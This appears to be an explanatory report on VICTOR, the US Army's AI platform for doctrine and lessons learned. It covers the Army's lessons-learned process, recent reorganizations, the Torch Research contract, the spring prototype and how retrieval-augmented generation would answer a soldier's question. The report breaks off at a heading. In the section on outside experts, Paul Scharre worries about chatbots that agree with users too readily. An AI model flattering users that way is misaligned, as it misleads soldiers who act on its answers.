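# VICTOR, the US Army's AI platform for doctrine and lessons learned

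## How the US Army records and shares what it learns

The US Army's Combined Arms Command, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, is building VICTOR, a mobile application and artificial intelligence (AI) platform, to answer soldiers' questions. VICTOR is meant to draw its answers from doctrine (the Army's official guidance on how its forces operate) and from the experience that units bring back from exercises and wars. The first testers received the application in August 2026, and the command planned to release it to the whole force that fall.

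The Army was collecting both kinds of knowledge decades before it had software that could answer questions about them. The material ranges from unreviewed to reviewed several times, so it helps to know how the Army sorts it.

### Doctrine, methods, lessons and observations

Doctrine carries the most authority. Richard Creed, who directs the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, described it to Task & Purpose, a military news site, as a "foundational language" that lets commanders and different kinds of units understand one another. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the more detailed, practical methods units use to carry out tasks, such as flying a small drone ahead of a patrol. They vary by place and over time. Paul Reese, who runs the Combined Arms Command's Transformation Integration Directorate, expects a soldier who transfers to another theater to need a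 new set, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). The line between doctrine and TTPs is blurry because some TTPs appear in approved manuals, while others are only one unit's practice.

The U.S. Army's *AR 11-33 Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022) is the governing regulation on learning from experience. Its glossary defines an observation as a note or comment from somebody who saw an event first-hand. An observation becomes a lesson after validation, a review of whether it is accurate and relevant and whether it points to something worth copying or fixing. A lesson becomes a lesson *learned* only when the Army has resolved the problem or adopted the practice, and a capability, process or procedure has changed as a result. People in and around the Army use "lessons learned" more loosely, for almost any checked observation that ought to change what units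 do.

| Kind of knowledge | Who stands behind it | How fast it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | The person who made it | At once |
| Lesson | The reviewers who validated it | After a report and a review; large units have 90 days to report |
| TTP | The unit that uses it, or the Army school that published it | As soon as a unit finds a better method; in a manual, at the next revision |
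| Doctrine | The Army as a whole | Traditionally over years |

### From an exercise to a manual

Suppose a platoon on an exercise finds that the opposing force keeps tracing the platoon's drones back to the operators' launch site. The unit first examines the problem itself in an after action review (AAR), where it discusses what happened and why, and it often writes up the result. *Military Training* (1995), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a complete write-up as covering the aims and limits of the exercise, who took part, what went well or badly, and what the unit recommends. At the Army's big combat training centers, outside observers and electronic instruments also record events, so the unit's account can be checked against those records.

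The observation then has to leave the unit, which may not happen. A 2018 Army directive made taking part in the lessons-learned process optional for commanders of brigades and smaller units. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, so the exemption covers most of the commanders who would first hear of a platoon's discovery. Headquarters can still order reports from particular exercises or deployments. For formations above brigade, the regulation is inconsistent. Its inspection checklist treats a report within 90 days as a requirement, but under several paragraphs of its chapter on responsibilities, senior commanders need only "encourage" one.

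If someone does send the platoon's observation up, it goes into the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS), a database that serves all the military services. Each major headquarters appoints and trains a lesson manager, and is supposed to have a way to decide which practices to adopt itself and which problems to forward. Until mid-2026, observations then went to the Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) at Fort Leavenworth. CALL ran the Army's program day to day, sent its own teams to collect observations at major events, and looked for patterns. Under the regulation, a pattern counts as a trend when at least three validated observations from multiple sources support it.

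CALL could then publish a handbook, bulletin or video, in coordination with the part of the Army responsible for the subject. This would give other units checked advice about hiding a launch site, though the advice would not have the authority of doctrine. A problem too large for one organization went to the Army Lessons Learned Forum, which has three levels: a working group of staff officers, a council of colonels under CALL's director, and a steering committee of generals under the commander at Fort Leavenworth. The forum could press for new equipment or for changes to training, organization or manuals.

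Changing a manual involves another set of reviewers. Creed's directorate usually writes the broad manuals, and the Army's Centers of Excellence, which are schools for branches such as maneuver and artillery, write the detailed ones. The Army Publishing Directorate issues the finished text. Drone doctrine is one example. According to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026), the Army added an instruction to "protect against constant observation" to its main operations manual in March 2025. A year later, and four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Maneuver Center of Excellence was still finishing its manual on how small units should use small drones. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, by contrast, published a paper on fiber-optic drones in August 2025.

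Some of that delay is deliberate. Creed thinks the Army can better decide what doctrine should say once units have expertise with the equipment, and a manual that prescribed a method too early would spread a mistake with official backing. The planning calendar causes other delays. Organizations propose subjects for the Army's annual collection plan by the end of December, and the plan comes out by August 1 for the fiscal year that starts in October. A question raised in December therefore waits at least nine months for planned collection, unless a senior leader orders a special effort.

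### New names for old offices

The Army reorganized most of these bodies in 2025 and 2026, and sources on VICTOR use both the old and the new names. Before then, CALL fell under the Combined Arms Center at Fort Leavenworth, which fell under the Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC). The Army closed TRADOC on September 26, 2025, after 52 years, according to Borgeson's *Turning the page* (2025). On October 2 it held the closing ceremony for Army Futures Command, which had handled modernization for seven years, and combined the two commands' work in a new Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), according to Breaking Defense's *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025). T2COM is headquartered in Austin, Texas. *Transformation and Training Command activated* (Borgeson, 2025) lists three commands under T2COM: one for recruiting, one for future concepts,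 and the Combined Arms Command.

The Combined Arms Command is the former Combined Arms Center. It also took its new name on October 2 and kept the same mission and authorities, as Woode (2025) announced in *U.S. Army Combined Arms Center Redesignated as U.S. Army Combined Arms Command*. It oversees doctrine, training, education and leader development across the Army. The initials CAC stayed the same, and the command allowed itself some weeks to replace signs and web pages, which probably explains much of the confusion between the two names. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, used both in one article in August 2026.

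CALL was supposed to continue under its own name after these changes, but it closed nine months later. The Army closed its parent organization, the Mission Command Center of Excellence, on June 30, 2026 (Stenson, 2026, *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*). By July 14, CALL had closed too, and many of the people and functions of both had moved to the new Transformation Integration Directorate (Woode, 2026, *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate*). CALL's page on the military's media site is now titled *Transformation and Lessons Learned Manager*, but the description below the title still uses the name CALL.

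The 2022 regulation assigns much of the work to three organizations that no longer exist: TRADOC, Army Futures Command and CALL. The tasks continue, but who validates a given lesson today is less clear than the regulation suggests. Reese told Woode that his directorate now holds "the complete life cycle of observation, change and assessment", meaning the same office can spot a problem, arrange a change and measure whether it worked. If this happens, it would address an old complaint about the Army's program. Reese said the full results might take a year or two to show. VICTOR is part of the same overhaul. *From Vision to Victory* (Monteleone, 2026), a set of T2COM briefing slides, lists "modernizing lessons learned through VICTOR" as one of nine efforts, alongside recruiting goals and the reform of military education.

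### What auditors found

GAO examined the Army's use of lessons several times in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1986 it reported that Army assessments of exercises repeatedly found the same deficiencies, and that the Army had no system for finding their causes. In 1993 GAO's *Army Training* found units still repeating many of the same mistakes at the combat training centers. When fighting broke out in the Persian Gulf, Army officials rushed to fix training problems that could lead soldiers to fire on their own side. The Army had identified most of those problems two years earlier. GAO thought the Army was good at identifying lessons but lacked a procedure for ranking them and for tracking whether its schools used them.

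The 1995 GAO report compared all the services and found the Army's program the strongest. Only the Army routinely analyzed its lessons for trends. It had used one such analysis to plan how to reduce friendly fire at its main training center, and incidents there then fell by more than 50 percent. This is the best evidence in these audits that a lessons-learned program can change what soldiers do, but it is a before-and-after comparison at one site, and GAO took most of its information on the Army from its own 1993 work.

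GAO's more striking figures came from the other services. Marine Corps officials estimated that they received fewer than half of the after-action reports on major exercises. One Air Force command had more than 4,000 lessons in its database, but in 1994 it received only about one request a week from its units. Navy staff said they seldom looked anything up because they were too busy and lacked the skills to find specific information quickly. An Air Force report on the 1992–93 operation in Somalia concluded that almost every problem there had been documented in earlier exercises and operations.

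GAO eventually marked all eight of its recommendations as implemented, though the explanations beside them suggest that the response was modest. None was addressed to the Army. The Marine Corps and the Navy replied that their systems already captured all lessons. The Navy lacked money for analysts and was considering using reservists. The Defense Department said that the Joint Staff did not have the resources to analyze trends.

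These figures are three decades old and mostly describe other services, so they cannot show how often Army units repeat mistakes now, but they help show which parts of the problem a tool like VICTOR could address. GAO judged that the services, apart from the Air Force, distributed their lessons adequately. The problems were reports that units never sent in, patterns that nobody looked for, fixes that nobody followed up, and databases that busy people did not know how to use. An application that answers plain questions could help a lot with the last problem, but it cannot by itself make up for reports that battalions never wrote. The 2018 exemption has, if anything, made such gaps more likely.

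### Many places to look

The Army justifies VICTOR by saying that its information is hard to find. The U.S. Army Combined Arms Command's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) describes lessons "locked away in disconnected data silos" and soldiers who spend valuable time searching several systems. Lt. Col. Jonathan Nielsen, who leads the project, describes "a haystack of links to websites and documents" that may not contain the answer. Reese said the Army had identified more than 1,600 databases, AFCEA reported. Their contents include after action reviews, professional papers, doctrine and course plans.

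The Army's doctrine and lessons are spread across several sources, though the announcement gives no figure for the time lost as a result. A company commander who wants to know how to use small drones in an attack might start with the field manuals from the Army Publishing Directorate. CALL's website has an April 2026 paper on this subject, in a list of several hundred titles that also covers topics such as shower and laundry operations. More CALL material is on a restricted site that requires a military identity card, and the raw observations are in JLLIS. These sources can conflict, and the newest is often the least widely checked. CALL had already tried to bring some of this material together in Quick-Fire, a dashboard that combined observations from JLLIS with doctrine, training tasks and readiness data.

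VICTOR is meant to improve on a list of documents by giving the commander a single written answer. Software that does this generally relies on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to requests. The model builds its reply piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of what came before, so its sentences can be wrong even when they are fluent.

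The Army's doctrine writers have already run into this. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, one of the officers who introduced AI tools at Creed's directorate, says in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) that models can invent facts or mix up their source materials. In one case, an AI tool wrote a doctrine test question from an outdated manual. The person preparing the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic. Creed requires his staff to have a human review every line a language model produces. A squad leader who asks VICTOR a question in the motor pool will usually do so because he does not know the manual, and he will have no expert at hand to check the answer.

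## What the Army has announced, shown and bought

Public information about VICTOR comes from contract records, press accounts of a prototype, and statements by the officials in charge. The contract records, the most reliable of these sources, show whom the Army agreed to pay, how much and for how long, but contain almost nothing about how the software works. The press accounts describe a demonstration in spring 2026, mostly by retelling interviews that Army officials gave to WIRED magazine. The Army's own statements date from August 2026, and a good part of them is about what VICTOR could not yet do.

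| Date | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 30, 2026 | The Army awards the VICTOR contract | Contract records |
| April 8, 2026 | WIRED describes a prototype with a forum and a chatbot | Second-hand press accounts |
| August 5, 2026 | The Combined Arms Command announces that a first group has the application | Army statement |
| Later in August 2026 | Paul Reese says the Army is starting to load its databases, with release from October | Trade press report of a talk |
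| December 6, 2026 | Still no public confirmation of a release to the whole force | Absence of reports |
| January 29, 2027 | The first contract period ends | Contract records |

### A contract with one bidder

The Army awarded the contract to Torch Research LLC, a small business in Leawood, Kansas. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* (2026) reprints the entry from the Pentagon's daily list of larger contracts. The Army committed $11,972,629 at the start, and the total could reach $43,930,459 if the work at Fort Leavenworth runs to January 29, 2031. The contract is firm-fixed-price, so Torch Research receives the agreed amount whatever its own costs. The money comes from operation and maintenance funds, which cover the Army's day-to-day running, rather than from research funds.

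As of February 10, 2026, the Army had promised about $12 million, or 27 percent, of VICTOR's possible $44 million price. HigherGov's *W900KK26CA008* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, dates from that day and omits any later payments. It gives January 29, 2027, as the end of the current period, and the Army will presumably decide by then whether to buy a second year. The remaining $31,957,830, spread over four years, comes to about $8 million a year, a third less than in the first year. That would fit a project with heavy setup costs, though the public records do not break the price down.

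The Pentagon's announcement calls the purchase a "Software as a Solution Program". This is probably a slip for "software as a service", the term in HigherGov's entry. Under such an arrangement the vendor runs the software and the customer pays for access. (The same entry credits the award to the Training and Doctrine Command, which had closed four months earlier.)

HigherGov's entry also carries the label "CSO-FAR". CSO stands for commercial solutions opening, a method the Pentagon uses to buy new technology. The agency publishes a description of a need or an area of interest and companies propose their own solutions, whereas in an ordinary purchase the agency specifies the work it wants done and compares the bids. *Subpart 212.70* (2026) of DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, requires experts to review each proposal and write a report on it. They look mainly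 at its technical merit and its importance to the agency's programs. The price must at least be fair and reasonable, but the reviewers do not have to compare proposals with one another. The product must be new, or a new use of something that already exists.

Only one company, Torch Research, bid on VICTOR. HigherGov lists the award as "full and open competition", which is legally correct. The statute behind the method, U.S. Code's *Authority to acquire innovative commercial products and commercial services*, counts the use of such a general call as competition and sets no minimum number of replies. DFARS allows the method only when officials can reasonably expect meaningful proposals with different technical approaches. The single bid does not prove that this expectation was unreasonable, but it left the Army with no second approach to compare.

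The public records give no reason for the lack of bidders. The requirement may have been narrow or the deadline short, or other firms may not have thought the work worth pursuing. The method can attract many vendors. Lynch (2025), in *Army Open Solicitation*, reported 27 vendors for a program to buy small loitering munitions. The Army ran that program through a standing call for proposals that uses commercial solutions openings among other tools.

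The single bid could matter beyond this contract, because the statute lets the Army give the same company a follow-on production contract without another competition, subject to approval. *Defense Commercial Solutions Opening*, a Defense Acquisition University guide, warns that buyers who use this method must deal carefully with data rights and software licenses. For VICTOR, somebody has to clean and index a very large body of Army documents. Unless the Army owns the result in a form that other software can use, changing vendors would mean redoing much of that work. The records do not show whether it does. The Pentagon did not have to send Congress a description of the product and the need it meets, because that rule applies to contracts above $100 million and VICTOR's ceiling is less than half that.

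### The company

Torch Research does business as Torch.AI. HigherGov's *Torch.AI* lists both names under one federal identification number and gives the company's founding date as March 2017 and its size as fewer than 500 employees. The company specializes in data infrastructure, which is software that finds, sorts and links information held in different systems.

Torch.AI's best documented government project is the System for Insider Threat Hindrance, or SITH, which the Pentagon bought to spot employees who might leak or steal information. Buchaniec (2022) reported on it for the defense technology site C4ISRNET. The company's NEXUS software combines government and commercial datasets and converts them into a form other programs can read. As an example, David Kervin, then the company's chief solutions officer, said the software would extract the relevant knowledge from a 10-gigabyte PDF and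 discard the rest. The results go into a "data mesh", where the software tracks duplicates and the easiest route to each piece of information.

The Army needs something very like this for VICTOR, with its hundreds of separate databases, and a firm that does this kind of work is a sensible choice. But neither the contract records nor the Army's statement names NEXUS as part of VICTOR. The step Kervin described also carries a risk, because software that reduces a field manual to its relevant knowledge has to drop the rest, which could include a warning or an exception.

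Kervin also told C4ISRNET that AI sorts data more accurately than other technologies and "can actually perform above 100%". He seems to have meant that a machine never stops working. Buchaniec's article contains no test results to support the accuracy claim, and C4ISRNET later corrected it to remove incorrect information the company had supplied about who created the SITH contract. So it is best to treat the firm's descriptions of its own products with some caution.

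Torch.AI has also worked for the Navy, announcing a contract with its Digital Warfare Office in August 2022, according to Intelligence Community News. Sweetspot's *TORCH RESEARCH, LLC*, a directory entry, puts the firm's Navy awards at $15.1 million and its Army awards at $6 million. The Army figure is half of what the Army committed to VICTOR on the first day, so the directory is either out of date or counts awards differently. If the Navy figure is roughly right, VICTOR's full value would be nearly three times that of all the firm's direct Navy work.

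### The prototype in April

Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, showed a prototype to WIRED in the spring. The fullest retelling is IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*. The prototype combined a forum with a chatbot called VictorBot. Soldiers could post questions and observations on the forum, which worked like Reddit, and others could reply from their own experience. VictorBot searched the posts, wrote an answer, and cited the threads it had used. Miller gave the example of a soldier asking how to set up electromagnetic warfare equipment, which detects or jams radio signals, for a particular mission. Without VICTOR, that soldier would have to find a specialist or search several manuals.

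Miller presented the citations as a protection against errors. They help because a soldier can open the thread and read the original post. But a forum post is only an observation, and it may not have been validated. IBTimes UK's phrase "verifiable Army records" suggests more checking than a forum provides. If five soldiers from one battalion post the same bad advice about an antenna, VictorBot could cite all five accurately and still give a wrong answer.

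Nielsen told WIRED that different brigades keep making the same tactical mistakes because knowledge stays inside units, IBTimes UK reported. GAO made much the same complaint in 1993. Nielsen also said that soldiers would eventually be able to upload images and video for the software to analyze. The Army did not mention that feature, the forum or the name VictorBot in its August statement. But it called VICTOR a "network engagement platform" and described soldiers sharing knowledge, so the platform may well still include some kind of forum.

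### Who built it, and with what data

Miller says in an IBTimes UK article that an outside vendor is helping to run VICTOR's underlying AI models and to fine-tune them, which means training them further on selected material. This contradicts the article's previous paragraph, which describes VICTOR as the Army's answer to its dependence on commercial companies such as Anthropic, a tool that the Army would build and control "entirely in-house". Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) likewise called VICTOR a rare case of the military building AI tools for itself.

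The contract shows that the Army bought software as a service, through a method that treats whatever it buys as a commercial product or service. In a picture caption from August, the U.S. Army Combined Arms Command also wrote of "configuring" the application. "In-house" is therefore accurate only in the sense that the Army manages the project and supplies the documents and testers. IBTimes UK's headline is also wrong to call VICTOR the Army's first chatbot, since the Army already had a general-purpose one, CamoGPT.

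Miller would not tell WIRED the vendor's name, on the grounds that the contract had not yet been publicly announced. However, the Pentagon had announced the Torch Research award by early February, and HigherGov's *Victor* (2026) shows that the Army's contracting office in Orlando posted a notice of it on February 26, almost six weeks before WIRED's article. The simplest explanation is that the vendor is Torch.AI and that Miller did not know the notice was out. He could also have meant another company, perhaps one that supplies the language models under a separate agreement. HigherGov listed no subcontractors in February, and neither the contract records nor the August statement names a model.

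IBTimes UK also wrote that the Army had trained the system on classified data from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but the evidence for this is thin. The remarks it quotes from Miller and Nielsen do not mention classified material, and Semafor, summarizing the same WIRED article, wrote only of "internal information". The August statement describes the contents as the doctrine library and soldiers' experience, and calls the platform secure, but does not mention classified data.

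The choice of device also counts against the claim. VICTOR is a mobile application, and Reese expects soldiers to use it on their cellphones, but military rules keep classified information off ordinary phones. VICTOR therefore most likely contains public manuals and what the Pentagon calls controlled unclassified information, which is too sensitive to publish but not secret. A separate classified version is possible, though no official is reported to have mentioned one. If VICTOR holds only unclassified material, its answers won't include everything the Army has learned from Ukraine or Iran, because some of that will be classified.

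The outlets also disagree about how the software uses its data. NDTV reported that the Army had used more than 500 data sources to train the model. Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Army Creates AI Chatbot to Support Frontline Decisions* describes the system as pulling from more than 500 repositories when someone asks a question. The second description fits better with a chatbot that links to particular posts, but Miller mentioned fine-tuning, so the work may also have involved some training.

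### What "launched" meant in August

On August 5 the Combined Arms Command announced that VICTOR had "launched this month to an initial group of innovators", made up of soldiers and Army civilians. The announcement does not include the size of the group or the names of any units. The testers were to try the system and suggest changes. The command planned several upgrades for the fall release.

VICTOR was at the pilot stage, although headlines suggested it was further along. Camden (2026) wrote in the body of *Army Combined Arms Command Launches VICTOR AI Knowledge Platform* that the command "is developing" the platform and that a pilot group was testing it. Later that month, Reese said at TechNet Augusta, a military communications conference, that VICTOR was in the prototyping phase, AFCEA reported. People from operational units and the Centers of Excellence were working through the user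 experience.

Reese also said that the Army was only beginning that week to ingest the databases it had identified, which means copying their contents into VICTOR and preparing them for search. Testers already had the application by then. They could report whether the screens made sense and whether the answers were too long, but they could not yet test how well VICTOR answers from the full collection. Good early reviews would therefore be weak evidence about the version planned for the whole force. A system may do well with a few hundred current manuals and get worse after thousands of reports that contradict them are added. Reese's schedule left at most twelve weeks between the first ingestion and the end of October.

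His account also complicates the August 5 statement's promise that VICTOR will connect the Army's existing systems and not replace them. A program can search a connected database live or search a copy of it. Reese's word "ingest" suggests copies, at least for much of the material. Both officials can be right if the old databases remain the official versions and VICTOR searches copies. But then someone has to update the copies whenever a manual changes, or soldiers will get answers from the old edition.

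The statement is vague about when a soldier would use VICTOR. It mentions a squad leader in the motor pool and a company commander in the field, but also combat leaders who must make "split-second, critical decisions". Typing a question into a phone and reading the reply takes too long for such decisions. It is more believable that soldiers would use VICTOR in the motor pool, or when planning and preparing for exercises. In the field, a commander would need a network connection, and phones emit signals that an enemy can locate. The command did not explain how VICTOR would handle either problem.

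### Five hundred repositories or 1,600 databases

In April the press accounts gave a figure of more than 500 repositories, and in August Reese spoke of more than 1,600 databases. The figures may count different things, so VICTOR's collection did not necessarily triple in four months. IBTimes UK described the 500 repositories as already feeding the system, while Reese's 1,600 were databases that the Army had found and was about to start ingesting. The smaller figure could cover only the sources that the prototype used, or it could be a count from earlier in the same search. A "repository" could also be a site that contains several databases. In the available reports, no official explains the difference.

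If the prototype drew on 500 repositories in April, it is odd that ingestion was only starting in August. Perhaps the prototype used a temporary collection and the Army started over for the permanent one. Or perhaps the 500 were also sources that the Army had identified but not yet loaded, and that distinction was lost as the story passed from Miller to WIRED and then to other outlets.

Neither figure would be a good measure of quality, even if it were exact. One database might hold the whole doctrine library and another a dozen reports from a single exercise. The databases also mix doctrine with material that has been checked much less. It would be more useful to know how many of the documents are current and whether VICTOR shows soldiers which kind of document an answer comes from.

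### Profiles and departures from doctrine

Reese described two further features at TechNet Augusta. One is a personal profile, which a soldier would set up on a cellphone and VICTOR would use to select observations, lessons and TTPs suited to the soldier's location. A drone operator in Alaska would get advice on flying in Alaska, and the profile would update when the operator transferred. This could save a good deal of reading, but it could also hide useful material, such as a jungle technique that would also work in snow, or advice for the soldier's current post if the profile still listed the last one. AFCEA's report does not indicate whether soldiers could switch the filter off.

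The other feature, for headquarters, would compare doctrine with observations from units and point out when a significant percentage of the force was not following it. Reese suggested that this might lead to changes in manuals and TTPs, and he wants to do the same with course plans and professional military education. He said people would make the decisions, and the software would help them work out what needs to change and how fast.

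This is potentially the more valuable of the two, since it addresses GAO's old complaint that nobody looked for patterns. But a percentage of the force is hard to estimate from the reports VICTOR will have. Units tend to write up what went wrong or was unusual, and for most of them reporting is optional. If VICTOR found that 40 percent of the reports on drone attacks described something the manual does not recommend, the figure for the force could be far lower, because units that followed the manual without trouble had no reason to write. Even with a correct figure, an analyst would have to read the reports and talk to the units to find out whether the doctrine was out of date or the units were badly trained.

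Software that checks reports against doctrine could also affect how candid they are. A battalion that knows about the check may write more carefully or leave out the part where it improvised. Reese did not address this in the remarks AFCEA reported.

### From September to December

Reese aimed to start the release in October 2026. As of December 6, 2026, neither the Army nor the defense press appears to have confirmed that VICTOR has reached the whole force. AFCEA's August report is the latest substantial account of the project.

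This does not prove a delay. The command's target was "this fall", which does not end until December 21, and Reese spoke only of beginning the release. The Army could have widened access unit by unit without an announcement. Seven news releases that the U.S. Army (2026) issued between October 12 and 29 covered subjects such as drones, missile interceptors and air conditioning, but not VICTOR. That is weak evidence of a delay, since the August statement came from the Combined Arms Command and not from Army headquarters. Still, the Army publicized a pilot in August, so it would probably publicize a full release too.

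VICTOR can be confused with the Line of Departure app, a separate product from Fort Leavenworth. U.S. Army's *New Line of Departure app puts lessons learned* describes the app as a mobile version of the Line of Departure website, which publishes articles for soldiers and has brought together the journals of the Army's branches since October 2024. The Army released the app in May 2026, and its publicity also promised lessons learned in soldiers' pockets.

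### What the large AI companies could do instead

WIRED also spoke to outside experts. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security worried about chatbots that agree with their users too readily. IBTimes UK reports that Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a former Pentagon policy adviser, saw the clearest near-term value in automating administrative and logistical work rather than in frontline decisions. She also thought the big AI laboratories were "obviously going to have a comparative advantage", and suggested that the Army might bring one in if VICTOR matured. CSET's *The US Army Is Building Its Own Chatbot for Combat* (2026) confirms that Kahn commented for the article but does not repeat her remarks, so the point about administrative work relies on IBTimes UK's paraphrase.

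Her view of the near-term value fits the squad leader in the motor pool better than the combat leader. OpenAI, one of the laboratories, reached soldiers before VICTOR's planned release. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its shared site for AI tools, and made it available for work with controlled unclassified information, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). That was less than four weeks after the Combined Arms Command announced its first testers. A soldier with access can now ask ChatGPT Mil about Army procedure, and much of the doctrine needed to answer is public.

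VICTOR probably cannot compete on the quality of its language model, and it may not need to. Torch.AI could already be using a large laboratory's model inside VICTOR. According to IBTimes UK, Nielsen argued that VICTOR would be one of the only sources with access to authoritative Army information. This is an exaggeration for published manuals, but it is more convincing for restricted reports and unit observations, provided that the Army keeps the collection current and marks superseded material. When the first contract period ends in January 2027, the Army will have to decide whether such a collection is worth about another $8 million a year.

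## How such a system answers a soldier's question

The value of that collection depends partly on whether VICTOR can find the right page and how it uses that page. The Army does not appear to have published VICTOR's internal design, but the prototype's answers cite sources, which suggests that it uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In this method, software finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) gave the method its name, and the big commercial chatbots now use a version of it when they search the web.

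A sergeant who has just moved from a jungle post to Alaska might open the app and type, "How should my squad employ a small drone?" The software goes through several steps before replying, and officials have described only some of them for VICTOR.

| Step | What officials have described | What is still inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingesting documents | Reese said loading began in August 2026 | How the Army cleans, labels and updates the copies |
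| Splitting and indexing | No details | That VICTOR uses passages and vectors at all |
| Applying the profile | A profile selects material suited to the soldier's location | Whether the profile hides other material or only ranks it lower |
| Checking permissions | A "secure" platform | Whether two soldiers can search different sets of documents |
| Writing the answer | "Synthesized answers"; Miller mentioned a vendor that runs and fine-tunes the models | Which model, and what instructions it gets |
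| Citing sources | The prototype cited forum threads | Whether the app points to the exact paragraph of a manual |

### From a manual to a ranked list of passages

Long before the sergeant asks anything, the software has to ingest the documents. It copies each file, extracts the text from PDFs, slides and scans, and removes page headers and duplicates. A well-designed system also labels each document with its date, its issuer, who may read it and any newer edition that replaces it. Errors at this stage are hard to notice later. If a scanned table of operating temperatures loses its rows and columns and becomes a string of numbers, the language model may still turn it into a confident-sounding sentence.

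The software then splits each document into passages, because a whole manual covers too much to match well against one question. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used longer pieces of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and started a new one every 256 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one piece would usually be whole in the next.

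Short passages can lose their context. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues got search snippets with different years, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events in the company's history. The same problem could occur with an Army manual if a passage included a rule about batteries but not the exception on the next page, or the name of the drone the rule applies to. Developers often copy the document's title and section heading into every passage to reduce this problem.

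Next, an embedding model, which is a separate AI model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the sergeant sends her question, the same kind of model turns it into a vector too, and the software looks for the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

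cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Lewis's and Cattan's teams used only the top of the fraction, which gives the same ranking if all the passage vectors are equally long.

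Suppose each vector had three numbers, standing for drones, cold and jungle. (In real vectors, the individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.) The sergeant's question is about drones and doesn't mention a place, so its vector is (1, 0, 0). A passage on drone batteries in the cold has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and one on flying under a jungle canopy has (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both passages score 0.80, so the software cannot rank the Alaskan advice higher based on the question alone.

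Vector search can match "drone" with "unmanned aerial system", although the two terms share no words. It is less dependable for exact strings such as a form number or a battery's model number, which older keyword search handles better. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026), a review of the field, classes the two approaches as dense and sparse retrieval. Many systems combine them, and VICTOR would probably need both because Army writing is full of designations and abbreviations.

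### What the profile changes

A profile can supply the location that the sergeant left out. One simple method is to add it to the question before the search. If the software adds "in Alaska", the question's vector might become (1, 0.5, 0). The passage on cold batteries then scores 0.98 and moves to the top, ahead of the jungle passage at 0.72. If her profile still listed her old post, the scores would be reversed, and she might not notice anything wrong with the answer. AFCEA's report does not explain whether the profile would update from personnel records after a transfer or whether the soldier would have to change it.

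The software could also use the profile as a filter and search only documents labeled "Alaska", but that would be riskier. The Army's general drone manual applies in Alaska but may have no location label, so a strict filter could remove the most authoritative source in the collection. Location is also only a rough guide to what a soldier needs. In July, the sergeant might get advice about frozen batteries when her problem is wildfire smoke.

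Permissions do need a strict filter. Companies usually give each employee a role that determines which documents they may open. According to *Permit* (2026), RAG systems often apply such rules by removing forbidden documents from the search results or by blacking out sensitive details in the finished answer. Removing the documents is safer because the model never reads them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defenses, warns that ordinary permission rules do not easily constrain what a model writes once it has the text. The review describes a second permission check just before the passages reach the model.

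Some designers use a language model to check access. *ARBITER* (2025) tested one on made-up roles and documents, and the model enforced access correctly 85 percent of the time. That may be useful as an extra safeguard, but the Army could hardly rely on it alone for restricted reports. Ordinary code that reads a label is more predictable, provided someone carried the right labels over from the original databases.

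The Combined Arms Command has called VICTOR secure without describing any of this. Even if the filter works perfectly, the sergeant could get an answer that looks complete but isn't. Suppose a restricted report, which she isn't allowed to read, shows that her type of drone loses its signal near a certain radio. VICTOR should leave the report out, but then its answer won't warn her about the radio. The app could add a line telling her to ask her unit's drone specialist, though in some cases even a hint that a report exists might reveal too much.

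### Writing and citing

The software now combines the sergeant's question, the best few passages and standing instructions into one text and sends it to the language model. Lewis and colleagues retrieved five or ten passages per question during training. The instructions typically tell the model to answer only from the passages and mark which passage supports each statement. The software then turns those marks into links.

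A citation made this way is useful, but the model generates it the same way it generates the sentence, and both can be wrong. The link may lead to a real paragraph that does not support the claim. Links also need to be precise enough to check easily. VictorBot cited threads, and a sergeant who has to read forty replies to find the relevant one will probably not bother. A link to a numbered paragraph in a manual, with its date beside it, would take seconds to check.

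The model can also draw on what it learned in training, regardless of its instructions. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Lewis's system answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. In VICTOR, this could put a statement, correct or not, next to an unrelated citation.

### Why "trained on" is probably the wrong description

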